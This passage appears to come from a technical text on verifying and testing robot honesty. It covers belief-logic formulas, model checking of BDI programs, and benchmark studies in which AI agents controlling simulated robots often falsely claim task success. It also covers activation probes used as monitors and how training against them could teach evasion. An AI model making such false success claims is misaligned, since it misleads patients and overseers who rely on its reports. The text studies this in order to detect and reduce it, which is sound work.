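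Once the rules are consistent, engineers can check a design against them. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an ALMI design in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks a rule. In it, a person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and five tocks pass before the call for help, although the rule allows four minutes. The engineers can then see where the robot lost time.

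But these rules only describe events, and AnnounceFault is the same event whether or not the robot's memory contains a record of a fault. To require honesty, the team needs a language that can also refer to what the robot believes.

### Three formulas about belief

Temporal logic adds time to ordinary logic, and researchers extend it with an operator for belief. The three formulas below use these symbols:

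- **G** means "at every moment from now on" (many papers write □ instead).
- **F**≤t means "at some moment within the next t seconds".
- **B** p means that the robot believes p, so p is in the decision layer's memory or follows from what is there.
- p alone means that p is true in the world.
- say p means that the robot is asserting p, by any channel.

The first formula forbids lying:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{say } p \rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,p)$$

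At every moment, if the robot asserts p, it believes p. The second requires timely disclosure of faults:

$$\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{B}\,\text{fault} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le t}\ \text{say fault})$$

Whenever the robot believes that there is a fault, it reports this within t seconds. The third requires accurate beliefs:

$$\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{B}\,p \rightarrow p)$$

Whatever the robot believes is true. The first and third formulas are timed versions of the "honest" and "undeluded" formulas from Evans and colleagues, so together they imply truthfulness, **G**(say p → p).

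The second formula starts from a belief, so a robot that never records a fault satisfies it without reporting anything. The maker therefore also has to show that faults reach memory, meaning that if there is a fault, the robot soon believes there is one. This is the reverse of accurate belief. DR3 has the same gap, because a rule that turns the ear lights orange whenever the decision layer believes an operator is connected does nothing if the message about the connection gets lost. The gateway avoids this problem by switching the lights itself.

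The no-lying formula can also be stricter than people expect. When the nursing-home robot refuses to open the curtains, it tells the user that they "cannot be opened" while the user is undressed. This is literally false, because the robot can open them and will if the user becomes distressed enough. If its memory records that the curtains work, the scripted sentence breaks the formula, but "I'm not allowed to open them yet" would be honest.

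### What intent adds

Philosophers usually require more for a lie than a mismatch between statement and belief. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews logical definitions against the philosophical literature. In this review, a lie requires a statement, an addressee, a speaker who believes the statement false, and an intention to deceive. The lie doesn't have to succeed, so an estate agent who praises bad parquet flooring to a customer has lied even if the customer is a carpenter who sees through it.

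Heidenreich finds only one modal-logic definition of lying that meets all these conditions, by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues in 2010:

$$C_{ij}\,p \ \land\ B_i\,\neg p \ \land\ I_i B_j\,p$$

Speaker i lies to listener j if i communicates p to j, believes that p is false, and intends j to believe p. Two earlier definitions, by Barry O'Neill and Martin Caminada, leave out the intention that j believe p. O'Neill's formula contains only the statement to a listener and the speaker's belief that it is false, although he derives from it an intention that the listener think the speaker sincere. Caminada's formula doesn't include a listener.

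The no-lying formula for robots is stricter than all three definitions because it also forbids what philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call bullshit, which is asserting something without believing it either true or false. If the care robot's memory contains nothing about the delivery and it announces success anyway, it has not lied by any of these definitions, but it has broken the formula, which requires the robot to believe everything it asserts.

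Adding an intent condition to the rule would permit some harmful statements. For example, a programmer might make the speech software announce success after every trip to spare patients worry. When a trip fails, the announcement contradicts the robot's memory, but nothing in that memory represents a goal of making the patient believe it. The intention was the programmer's, so the robot has not lied by Sakama's definition. An engineer who wants to protect the patient should therefore leave intent out of the rule.

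A condition about intent also separates lies from jokes and stories. An estate agent who jokingly names an absurd price isn't lying, and neither is a care robot that reads a grandchild a story containing the words "I am a dragon". Without that condition, the maker has to exclude stories some other way, for example by not counting text that the robot reads aloud as an assertion. Intent also separates withholding information from merely not mentioning it. The robot always leaves many facts unsaid, but it withholds one only when its silence is meant to leave the listener with a false belief. Engineers can make this distinction with the disclosure requirements, which list the facts the robot must not leave unsaid.

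Deception is harder to define. Heidenreich requires that it succeed and that the deceiver supply evidence, which need not be false or even a statement. For example, the agent could truthfully say that the parquet shines, intending the customer to infer that it is good quality. None of the logical definitions in the review meets every condition for deception. The no-lying formula also misses deception by true statements. If the care robot says "I opened my gripper at your table", it states something it believes, but the patient will conclude that his tablets are there.

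### Running every branch of a program

To prove the no-lying formula, engineers need a program whose beliefs they can inspect. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs store their beliefs explicitly. The agent in Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell's self-explaining rover is a BDI program. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the beliefs, and a list of steps. For example, the care robot might have a plan that is triggered when it acquires the goal "deliver", applies if it believes that it is at the table, and opens the gripper.

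Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check such programs with a tool called Agent Java PathFinder. Many model checkers work on a simplified description of a program, which an engineer has to write and may get wrong. This one runs the program itself on a special version of Java's virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. It works roughly as follows:

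1. Engineers list every perception the program could receive, such as "box seen" or "thruster broken".
2. When the program asks what it perceives, the tool picks one combination of perceptions and lets the program continue.
3. At the end of that branch, the tool goes back to the last choice, picks another combination and runs the program again from there.
4. It continues until it has covered every branch, checking the formula as it goes. If the formula fails, the engineers get the run that broke it.

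One of the branches covers a camera that sees a box one moment and nothing the next, so engineers don't need a theory of how cameras behave. The tool can finish only if the program has a finite number of distinct states, where a state is a snapshot of the program at one moment. Its property language covers beliefs, intentions and actions, and includes operators for "always" and "eventually" but not for "within t seconds". The tool could therefore prove that the care robot eventually reports a fault, but a team would need another method, such as tock-CSP, to check DR4's ten-second limit.

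In Dennis and colleagues' simplest example, a robot searches a 3×3 grid for a person buried in rubble. Each time the robot looks, the tool tries both possibilities, that the robot sees a person and that it doesn't. They proved that the robot never believes it can leave unless it also believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square.

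Neither result proves that the robot will find anyone. To prove that, the researchers added three assumptions: the sensors detect a person exactly when there is one in the square, the robot is where it believes it is, and the person stays still. A separate theorem prover could then derive that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.

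The same paper proves a property very close to never lying. Several satellites fly in formation, and each tells a lead agent, the program that assigns their positions, when it is holding its assigned position. Dennis and colleagues proved that a satellite sends this message only if it believes it is holding that position. The check covered 472 states and took 3 minutes 15 seconds on a laptop. They treated the accuracy of the satellite's belief as a separate assumption about its sensors.

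The satellite software was already working and had been through simulation and physical tests when the researchers checked it. Model checking still found cases the tests had missed, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. The researchers added plans to handle these cases.

### When the decision is right and the outcome is bad

A robot can also make every decision correctly and still fail to do what its designers wanted. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a robot that tries to reach a target while keeping people from walking into a hole. Before the robot moves, a component called the consequence engine simulates each possible action, predicts who would get hurt, and discards the worse options.

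They built a 5×5 grid with the hole in the middle and two simulated people, each with a 50 per cent chance of stepping towards the hole at every turn. The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because the second person sometimes does. A second tool, which calculates probabilities, found that this happens about 72 per cent of the time and that the first person never falls. The robot's first move takes it to a far corner, which leaves the hole between the robot and the second person.

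The researchers then checked the engine in isolation. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes, which gives 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will end with a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. The engine had worked as intended, and the second person fell because the robot had no safe way to reach them in time.

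| System | Property | Size of the check | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search robot | Believes it can leave only if it believes the person is found or the area is empty | 3×3 grid | Not reported | Proved |
| Search robot | Eventually believes it has visited every square if it never believes it sees a person | 3×3 grid | Not reported | Proved |
| Satellite | Reports that it is holding its position only if it believes so | 472 states | 3 min 15 s | Proved |
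| Satellite whose three thrusters can fail | Eventually believes it is in position or that a thruster is broken, if planning succeeds | 16,609 states | 1 h 18 min 42 s | Proved |
| Ethical robot | Reaches its target | 5×5 grid, two people | Not reported | Proved |
| Ethical robot | Nobody falls into the hole | 5×5 grid, two people | Not reported | Not proved |
| Consequence engine alone | Selects an action that drops a person into the hole only if all the others would too | Four actions, four possible outcomes each | Not reported | Proved |

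The method's main practical limit is the time checking takes. Checking a related property for a satellite whose thrusters never fail took only 33 states and ten seconds. But each yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations at every step, so a care robot with 20 of them would have about a million. A computer twice as fast would make up for only one more perception. Dennis and colleagues had to leave out some perceptions to keep their checks manageable. They also assumed that perceptions change only when the program acts, not while it is reasoning.

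### A proof about a pill box

A small delivery program for the care robot could have three rules:

1. If the robot believes that it is at the table with the box, it opens its gripper.
2. If it is at the table and the gripper sensor reports "open", it records "delivered".
3. If "delivered" is in memory, it says "Your tablets are on the table."

For rule 2, the program receives two perceptions, "at table" and "gripper open", so there are four combinations. In three of them it records nothing and stays silent. In the fourth, it records "delivered" and then speaks. The robot never speaks without the record, so the tool proves the no-lying formula:

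$$\mathbf{G}(\text{say delivered} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\text{delivered})$$

Now the pill box has jam on it and sticks to one of the robot's fingers. The gripper opens, the sensor correctly reports "open", and the program records "delivered". The robot tells the patient that his tablets are on the table, but they are still in its hand. The proof contains no error, but truthfulness also required the robot's belief to be accurate, **G**(**B** delivered → box on table), and the team had only assumed that. The model checker could not test this assumption because it ran only the program, which contains no actual box. Adding a simulated table would help only if the simulation's programmer had thought of boxes that stick.

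The team changes rule 2 so that the program records "delivered" only if the vision software also reports a box on the table. There are now eight combinations, and the no-lying formula still holds. The new version relies on the assumption that a box is on the table whenever the vision software reports one, rather than on every box landing there when the gripper opens. Engineers can test this new assumption with real cameras and tables.

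The team could have found the flaw in the first version by checking a different formula: the robot says "delivered" only if it believes it has seen the box on the table. The tool would have returned a counterexample in which the robot is at the table, the gripper is open and nobody has looked for the box. A proof establishes only the formula the team checked, and the no-lying formula doesn't cover whether "delivered" has a sensible definition.

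Even so, the no-lying proof can catch mistakes that are easy to miss in the code. Suppose a programmer has the robot prepare its sentence, move its arm out of the way and then speak. While the arm is moving, a new picture shows that the box has fallen, and the program deletes "delivered", but the robot still speaks the prepared sentence. A tester might never drop a box at that moment, but the model checker tries a change of perception after every action and finds this sequence. Once the team has fixed such errors, every false report of a delivery must come from a false belief, so false reports can't be more common than false records of "delivered".

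This robot either believes something or doesn't, but real sensors give uncertain readings. Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, study programs whose beliefs are probabilities. In their example, a robot uses a sensor to look for coffee. The sensor detects the coffee 80 per cent of the time when the robot is in the right place, and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it is one step away. The robot believes that the sensor is perfect, so a single false alarm can make it certain that it has arrived. If it then said "I'm sure I've found the coffee", the statement would match its belief but be wrong. Liu and Lakemeyer also prove that verifying such programs is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program, but they identify a special case that an algorithm can decide.

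### Contracts between components

A proof about the decision layer is therefore useful only with a clear list of its assumptions about the rest of the robot. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) give each component a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. They developed the method for robots built with the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework in which separate programs exchange messages, and tried it on a rover that inspects a nuclear storage site.

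When one component feeds another, the guarantee of the first must imply the assumption of the second. In simplified form, the rule for two components is:

$$\frac{A_1 \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,G_1 \qquad A_2 \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,G_2 \qquad G_1 \Rightarrow A_2}{A_1 \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,G_2}$$

A is an assumption, G with a number is a guarantee, and **F** without a time limit means "eventually". If the three statements above the line hold, so does the one below it: when the first component's assumption is met, the second component eventually delivers what it guarantees. The care robot needs three components for its delivery report:

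| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision software | The room is lit and the lens is clean | It reports "box on table" only when the box is there | Tests |
| Decision layer | The vision reports are accurate | It records "delivered" only when the box is there | Model checking |
| Speech | The record is accurate | It says "delivered" only when the box is there | Model checking, if it uses fixed sentences |

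Chained together, the contracts imply that the robot's reports of success are true as long as the room is lit and the lens is clean. Writing down the assumption about the lens lets an assessor ask who checks it. The first row is the weak point because it depends on vision software. Luckcuck and colleagues expect engineers to test learned components of this kind, and testing gives an error rate rather than a guarantee. If the software wrongly reports a box in 2 of every 100 failed deliveries, the other two components will turn those 2 errors into false statements even if they work correctly.

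The researchers' tool also generates monitors, small programs that watch the messages between components while the robot runs and raise an alarm if a guarantee fails. The monitors don't check assumptions. The contracts already cover an assumption that another component guarantees, but the researchers note that assumptions about the environment need separate treatment. For the care robot, that means adding a check on the lens, such as one that uses the printed pattern on the gripper. Monitoring the vision software's guarantee is harder because the monitor needs a separate source for the box's location, which the tray switch could provide.

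### When a neural network chooses the words

The method doesn't extend to a large neural network that generates its own statements. One obstacle is that such a network stores no list of beliefs, so the formula **B** delivered has nothing to refer to.

Even if researchers found a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, there would be far too many cases to check. A model that chooses 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible sentences, not counting the camera images that might prompt them. The satellite check took more than an hour for 16,609 states. The formula's "say delivered" is also hard to define, because the network can make the same claim indirectly.

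Defenders of formal methods can reply that engineers don't have to verify the network if a smaller program controls what the robot says aloud. Calinescu and colleagues propose something similar for SLEEC rules. Their guardrails run alongside a learned system, monitor its perceptions and decisions, and block actions that break a rule. Because the guardrails are separate from the system's core, engineers can update them without fully retraining it.

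The checker that requires evidence for each claim is a natural candidate. It might distinguish four kinds of sentence: a claim of success, a claim of failure, an admission of doubt, and everything else. The evidence may show the box, show an empty table or be missing, and the camera may pass or fail its check. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, which a model checker can cover almost instantly. Engineers could then prove that, whatever the network generates, the robot never releases a claim of success unless the camera has passed its check and the evidence shows the box.

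This is a good reply for lies about deliveries, but it changes whose belief the formula describes. **B** now refers to the checker's evidence, so nobody learns what the network "believed". The proof also assumes that the checker sorts sentences correctly. If another neural network does the sorting, engineers have to test that network, and its errors carry over into the robot's speech. Restricting delivery reports to fixed sentences reduces this problem.

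A program that only blocks sentences can't ensure timely disclosure, because it can't make the robot speak. If the robot drops the tablets and the network generates only remarks about the weather, there is no false claim to block, and the patient never hears about the fault. The small program therefore also has to start the failure report itself, using a fixed sentence and its own timer. Engineers can then prove that the report follows whenever the program records a fault, but recording the fault still depends on the sensors.

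## Testing whether robots report their results truthfully

Engineers can use a proof to verify the small program that releases a robot's statements, but not a neural network that decides when to say "done", so they have to measure how often the network is wrong. In the usual test, the robot attempts a task and ends the attempt by reporting the result, and an independent checker determines what happened. The robot never sees the checker's verdict, because it could then just repeat it.

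For the care robot, the checker could be an observer at the bedside who can't hear the robot's report. Each attempt that ends in a claim falls into one of four combinations:

| | Robot claims success | Robot claims failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Box on the table** | Correct report | False alarm: the patient may ask for the tablets again |
| **Box somewhere else** | False success claim: the patient may miss a dose | Correct report |

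A false success claim is a report that a task is done when it is not. Testers also have to count attempts that end without any claim and record DR4's third answer, "I cannot tell", in a separate column.

The checker can be wrong too. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, adapted simulated tasks from an older benchmark whose checks didn't always match the instructions. The instruction for opening a laptop let the robot use either arm, but the older check required a particular one, so it would have counted an honest "done" as false whenever the robot used the other. In another task, the older check could accept bread that the robot was still holding above the pan. The researchers corrected both checks. The care robot's maker has to settle similar questions before counting anything, such as whether a box hanging half over the table's edge is "delivered".

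### One set of counts, two error rates

CodeActionBench has 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls, hanging a mug on a rack and opening a microwave. A general-purpose AI model controls a simulated two-armed robot by calling functions or writing short programs, using ordinary colour images to see the scene. Lyu and colleagues tested nine configurations, each combining a model with a harness. The harness is the software that passes images and commands between the model and the robot. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for 75 attempts in all. To end an attempt, the model called a function with a short report and a true-or-false claim of success.

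These are the results for the three most successful configurations:

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| … claimed as successes | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| … claimed as successes | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| … admitted as failures | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| … without a claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
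| Share of failures claimed as successes | 15.0% | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| Share of success claims that were false | 5.3% | 26.5% | 26.8% |

The last two rows divide the same false claims by different totals. For Opus 5 with the reference harness:

$$\frac{13}{38} \approx 34.2\% \qquad\qquad \frac{13}{36+13} \approx 26.5\%$$

The first figure measures what the model does after it fails. The second measures how far its reports of success can be trusted, and it depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. Suppose two care robots report success after every trip, but one delivers the medicine 60 per cent of the time and the other 99 per cent. Both report every failure as a success, yet 40 per cent of the first robot's reports are false and only 1 per cent of the second's. Neither robot's reports help a patient tell a successful trip from a failed one, but the patient would still be much better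 off with the second robot because it delivers the medicine more often.

In a March 2026 study that came close to this case, *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues had four language models control a simulated household robot. Its tasks were to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard, and then to swap the mug and the cube. The model ended each task with a report that included a status, which the researchers compared with the state of the simulation. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 617 of its runs, but it had failed about 75 of them, all swaps. It therefore reported every failure as a success, although only 12 per cent of its success reports were false.

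GPT-4.1 failed 45 of its 81 swaps, and Qwen3 Coder failed about 190 of its 720 runs across both tasks. Both models sometimes claimed success after a failure. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 34 of its runs, so they don't show how it would report a failure.

False claims can also cause later errors. Shaji and colleagues let the robot store each report in a memory that it could search before the next task. Each run was labelled a success or failure according to the model's own judgement, so the robot could later retrieve a failed plan labelled as a success. The researchers suspect that this is why Qwen3 Coder did slightly worse at swapping as its memory filled.

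### Higher rates in RUIBench and VIGIL

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated tasks, from the Tower of Hanoi to inserting a graphics card. Each agent used 13 interfaces, with commands ranging from single joint movements to whole operations such as "pick" and "place".

Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1 per cent of its failed episodes and Codex at the end of 70.9 per cent, which is consistent with 96 of 117 failures and 78 of 110. Of all completion claims, 26.0 per cent of Claude Code's and 21.8 per cent of Codex's were false. Claude Code's completion claims were therefore false about as often as Opus 5's in CodeActionBench, even though Claude Code claimed success after more than twice as large a share of its failures.

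The failures were often visible to the camera. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh session, the instruction and the last camera images the agent had received before it declared the task complete. The model identified 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's, and it confirmed more than 95 per cent of each agent's true claims. The comparison covers 23 of the 30 tasks. It excludes six whose result is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent solved. The model would presumably do worse on those six, and also when an object is hidden from view, such as a pill box behind a tissue.

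In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a test called VIGIL that gives each model two scores. One is for how often the goal was met at the end of an episode, and the other is for how often it was met and the model also reported correctly. They ran 20 models through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. Some tasks only required the model to say whether a lamp was on, while others required it to find an object and move it. The model saw one image per step and got no signal that an action had worked.

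Two models that met the goal about equally often could differ widely in how often they also reported correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 met the goal in 40.4 per cent of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9 per cent, but they met it and reported correctly in 37.1 and 17.4 per cent respectively. InternVL's reporting failures were mostly missing reports. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which it met the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mainly by driving around.

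Other models reported too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in 69.9 per cent of episodes, GPT-5.4 in 54.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6 per cent. These are shares of all episodes, including successful ones, so they look lower than the RUIBench figures. Gemini failed to meet the goal in only 42.3 per cent of episodes, so its 24.6 per cent is between 55 and 58 per cent of its failures.

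### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex software, reported 15.0 per cent of its failures as successes in CodeActionBench and 70.9 per cent in RUIBench, so the model alone can't explain the difference.

| Study | Sample | How an attempt could end | False success claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 75 attempts for each of 9 configurations | One call with a true-or-false claim, or a budget limit | 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failures for the three best |
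| Bai and colleagues | About 390 episodes for each of 2 agents | Separate "done" and "give up" commands, or a limit | 82.1% and 70.9% of failures |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 episodes for each of 20 models | One report with a status, or a limit | 24.6% to 69.9% of all episodes for the three models above, including some wrong reports of other kinds |
| Shaji and colleagues | 34 to 720 runs for each of 4 models | One report with a status, or repeated refusal | 100% of failures for DeepSeek V3.1 |

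Missing claims lower the rate of false claims without making a model more truthful. In CodeActionBench, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without a claim, usually because the model ran out of function calls or simulated time. Claude Sonnet 5 made one false success claim in 75 attempts, but it made no claim in 70 of them. In the 146 failures that ended in a claim, about half the claims (74) were false. This share was nearly identical for the two Opus 5 configurations (13 of 27 and 11 of 23), and Opus looked more truthful in Claude Code only because it ran out of time more often.

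Missing claims explain little of the gap for Astra, which admitted 14 of its 20 failures in CodeActionBench. How an attempt ends may matter more. CodeActionBench requires a true-or-false answer in the call that ends the attempt, so the model has to consider the question. In RUIBench, the agent has to choose a separate command to give up, which a model trained to finish tasks may be less likely to do. This is a guess, since nobody has run the same tasks with only the ending changed. That experiment would be easy to run, and the care robot's maker should want the result before designing the command that ends a delivery.

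Poor vision can also lead a robot to report false results, but it isn't the only cause. Shaji and colleagues took object positions directly from the simulator and gave them to the models as text, so the models could not mistake a tissue for a pill box. Three of the four models still claimed successes that had not happened.

Instructing models to check before reporting success did not prevent false reports. VIGIL instructs models not to report success merely because the scene looks plausible, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 still made false reports in more than half of all episodes. Both are older than the models in the first two studies, and newer models may follow such an instruction better. Chen and colleagues also tried different prompts with some of the open models, but their reporting changed little.

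Some reports appear false because the model used the wrong vocabulary. In episodes that asked about an object's state, RoboBrain2.5-4B had the object in view 94.4 per cent of the time but got none of the reports right. It answered "success" or "fail" when the test required "on", "off", "open" or "closed". A tester who looked only at the score might conclude that the model couldn't recognise the object's state.

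### What reduced false claims

Bai and colleagues tried telling the agent when a grasp or placement had failed. Their automatic checks agreed with human labels 97.3 per cent of the time for grasps and 80.0 per cent for placements. In 60 episodes without the checks, agents reported 87.5 per cent of failures as successes. The share was 81.2 per cent when the checks told the agent about failed actions, and 75.0 per cent when the software also retried the failed action.

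The number of false claims barely changed. The percentages are consistent with false claims in 14 of 16 failures with no checks, 13 of 16 when failed actions were reported, and 15 of 20 with retries. Reporting failed actions therefore prevented about one false claim. With retries there was one more false claim than with no checks, and the share fell only because there were more failures. Only 2 of 32 retries rescued a failed grasp. A robot can also grasp and place every object correctly and still get the task wrong, for example by delivering yesterday's pill box.

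In another comparison, the share of failures claimed as successes rose while the number of false claims fell. When Claude Code switched from making one movement at a time to writing programs that combined several movements and could look at the scene in between, its success rate over 90 episodes rose from 57.8 to 75.6 per cent. It claimed success in about 27 of 38 failures (71.1 per cent) before the change and 19 of 22 (86.4 per cent) after it. The programs seem to have removed many of the failures that the agent would have admitted. A maker who tracked only the share of failures claimed as successes would reject a change that led to eight fewer false reports.

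Feedback about movement had mixed effects in VIGIL. Chen and colleagues told models when an object was out of reach or the path was blocked, but not whether they had met the goal. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro met the goal and reported it correctly in 13.0 percentage points more episodes, and its false reports fell by 9.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23.0 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points. It also ran out of steps more often before making a report, so some episodes that would have ended in a false report may have ended with no report. Qwen3.6-27B's correctly reported successes rose by 12.1 points, but its false reports also rose, by 4.0 points.

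Having the robot look again before it reports is the most promising change, but the evidence for it is indirect. In RUIBench, Claude Code made 69.7 per cent of its false claims, and Codex 92.1 per cent, without another observation after the last action. The fresh judge's results show that a second look at the same images could catch most of these claims. But the judge ran after the episodes had ended, so the agents could not respond to it. A maker could have such a judge check claims before the robot speaks them, as one form of the checker that demands evidence for each claim. The agent and the judge can still make the same error when they use the same images, as with the smeared lens.

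### Dishonesty, error or a way out

Comparing a model's claims with outcomes measures its truthfulness but not its honesty, so it doesn't establish why the model falsely claims success. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, between 65 and 88 per cent of false success reports came when the model had made no progress towards the goal. The researchers suggest that the model may have misjudged the situation, or that it may report success as a default way to end the episode, whatever the evidence. They acknowledge that VIGIL's interface cannot distinguish between these explanations.

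The fresh judge in RUIBench also doesn't establish whether the agent had recognised its failures when it made its claims. For Codex, the judge was the same model as the agent, so the model was clearly able to recognise most of the failures. But it may have missed them in its own work, just as a person may miss a typing error in their own letter and spot it at once in somebody else's.

Some of the reports even mentioned what had gone wrong. In one episode, Codex had to stand dominoes in a row so that they would topple onto a bell. It wrote that one domino had fallen during handling, but still declared the task complete. An agent that wanted to conceal the failure probably would not have mentioned the domino. More likely, Codex did not work out what the fallen domino meant for the task. A patient told "Your tablets are delivered; the box fell while I was handling it" would be confused, but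 much better off than if told only that the tablets were delivered.

In a better test, the tester would save the model's session just before the model makes its claim, then continue from that point in three separate copies. In the first, the tester asks a neutral question, such as "Where is the pill box?", and the answer does not end the task. In the second, the tester replaces the last image with one that shows the opposite result. In the third, the model can stop without making any claim.

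| What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It answers "on the table", then claims success | Error: it misjudged the scene |
| It answers "on the floor", then claims success | Dishonesty: the claim contradicts its own answer |
| It claims success whichever image it sees | The claim doesn't depend on the evidence |
| It takes the new exit, and most false claims disappear | It was using the claim as a way to stop |

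The last two rows describe something closer to bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, than to lying.

How to fix a false report depends on its cause. If the robot misjudged what it saw, better cameras or a second look can correct the error, but they won't help if the model doesn't use the image. A model that says "done" just to end a task may only need a better way to end it. If the model contradicts its own answers, the maker should check whether training rewarded it for claiming success.

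The neutral question may prompt the model to examine an image it had previously ignored. The answer would then show what the model concluded after the question rather than before it. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity instead.

### Reading the network's internal activity

As a neural network processes an image or a sentence, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict something from them. For false success claims, the method would go roughly like this:

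1. Run several thousand attempts and save the activations from just before each claim.
2. Label each attempt with the checker's verdict, not with the model's claim.
3. Train the probe to predict the verdict from the activations.
4. Test it on tasks and rooms that it has not seen.

If the probe predicts "failed" in most cases where the model went on to claim success, the network held information about the failure that was missing from its report. This would be evidence against a simple failure of vision as the explanation for the false claims. It would also be the closest substitute for looking up a record such as "box on table", which the network doesn't store.

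If a probe of a model's activations indicates failure when the model claims success, that does not prove the model was dishonest. The probe may have learned to recognise difficult tasks, which fail more often, rather than failure in the particular attempt. Even if the probe does detect the failure, the network may not use that information, and information it doesn't use would not count as a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the activations that the probe relies on and checking whether the model's claim changes.

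None of the four studies looked inside a model in this way. Several used models whose weights are public, such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, so other researchers could add the measurement. Outsiders can't add it for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because they can reach those models only through the companies' services. A robot maker that rents such a model would depend on the model's provider for this evidence.

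A probe could also be useful as an alarm, even if nobody settles what it detects. Imagine one that catches 80 per cent of false success claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. Opus 5 with the reference harness made 13 false and 36 true success claims. On average, the alarm would let through 2.6 of the false ones and 32.4 of the true ones:

$$\frac{2.6}{2.6+32.4} \approx 7.4\%$$

The share of false claims would fall from 26.5 to about 7 per cent, and the robot would needlessly express doubt about three or four good results. The detection rates behind these figures are invented, so a maker would have to measure the real ones on its own robot. If a developer trains the model by rewarding it for not setting off the alarm, the model may learn to make false claims that the probe misses.

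### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make the care robot fail 300 deliveries, and it never claims success. The true rate of false claims could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no false claims in 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

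If a robot fails 300 times in testing and never reports a failure as a success, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it claims fewer than about 1 per cent of such failures as successes. When there are no false claims, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of failures. If the robot makes one false claim in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would need 473 failures with no more than one false claim to bring it below 1 per cent.

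Only failures count towards the 300. A robot that fails one delivery in twenty would need about 6,000 ordinary deliveries to produce that many, so testers will want to cause some failures themselves, for example by putting jam on the box or moving the table. These may be easier to notice than natural failures, so the sample should include both.

By this standard, the published samples are small. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 times in CodeActionBench. Even if it had made no false claims about those failures, the upper limit on its rate of false claims would have been about 14 per cent. It made 3, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 3 and 38 per cent, assuming the attempts were independent.

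That assumption is doubtful because CodeActionBench uses one fixed scene per task and repeats it three times. The care robot's testers would have the same problem on a larger scale if they repeated each of 30 room arrangements ten times. If the robot always behaves the same way in the same arrangement, they have 30 independent results, not 300, and the upper limit is about 9.5 per cent. Three hundred different failures, spread over many homes, lighting conditions and types of pill box, would be far better evidence than 300 repetitions in a showroom.

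The limit also applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. The false-claim rates in all four studies come from simulation. Bai and colleagues also ran 650 episodes on a real robot arm, where Claude Code succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent on the same five tasks in simulation. If it still claimed success after 82 per cent of its failures, and after all of its successes, more than half of its completion claims would be false.

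A robot could pass the test by never claiming success, so the maker also has to report how often the robot claims success when a delivery has succeeded.

Even if robots report only 1 per cent of their failed deliveries as successes, a large fleet will make many false reports. A robot that makes four deliveries a day and fails 5 per cent of them will fail about 73 times a year, so 1,000 such robots will make about 730 false reports a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the medicine being delivered. The maker also has to start a new count after any change to the model, including one that a supplier makes without notice, because the earlier failures occurred with different software.

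## Testing the plans, reasons and doubts a robot states before it acts

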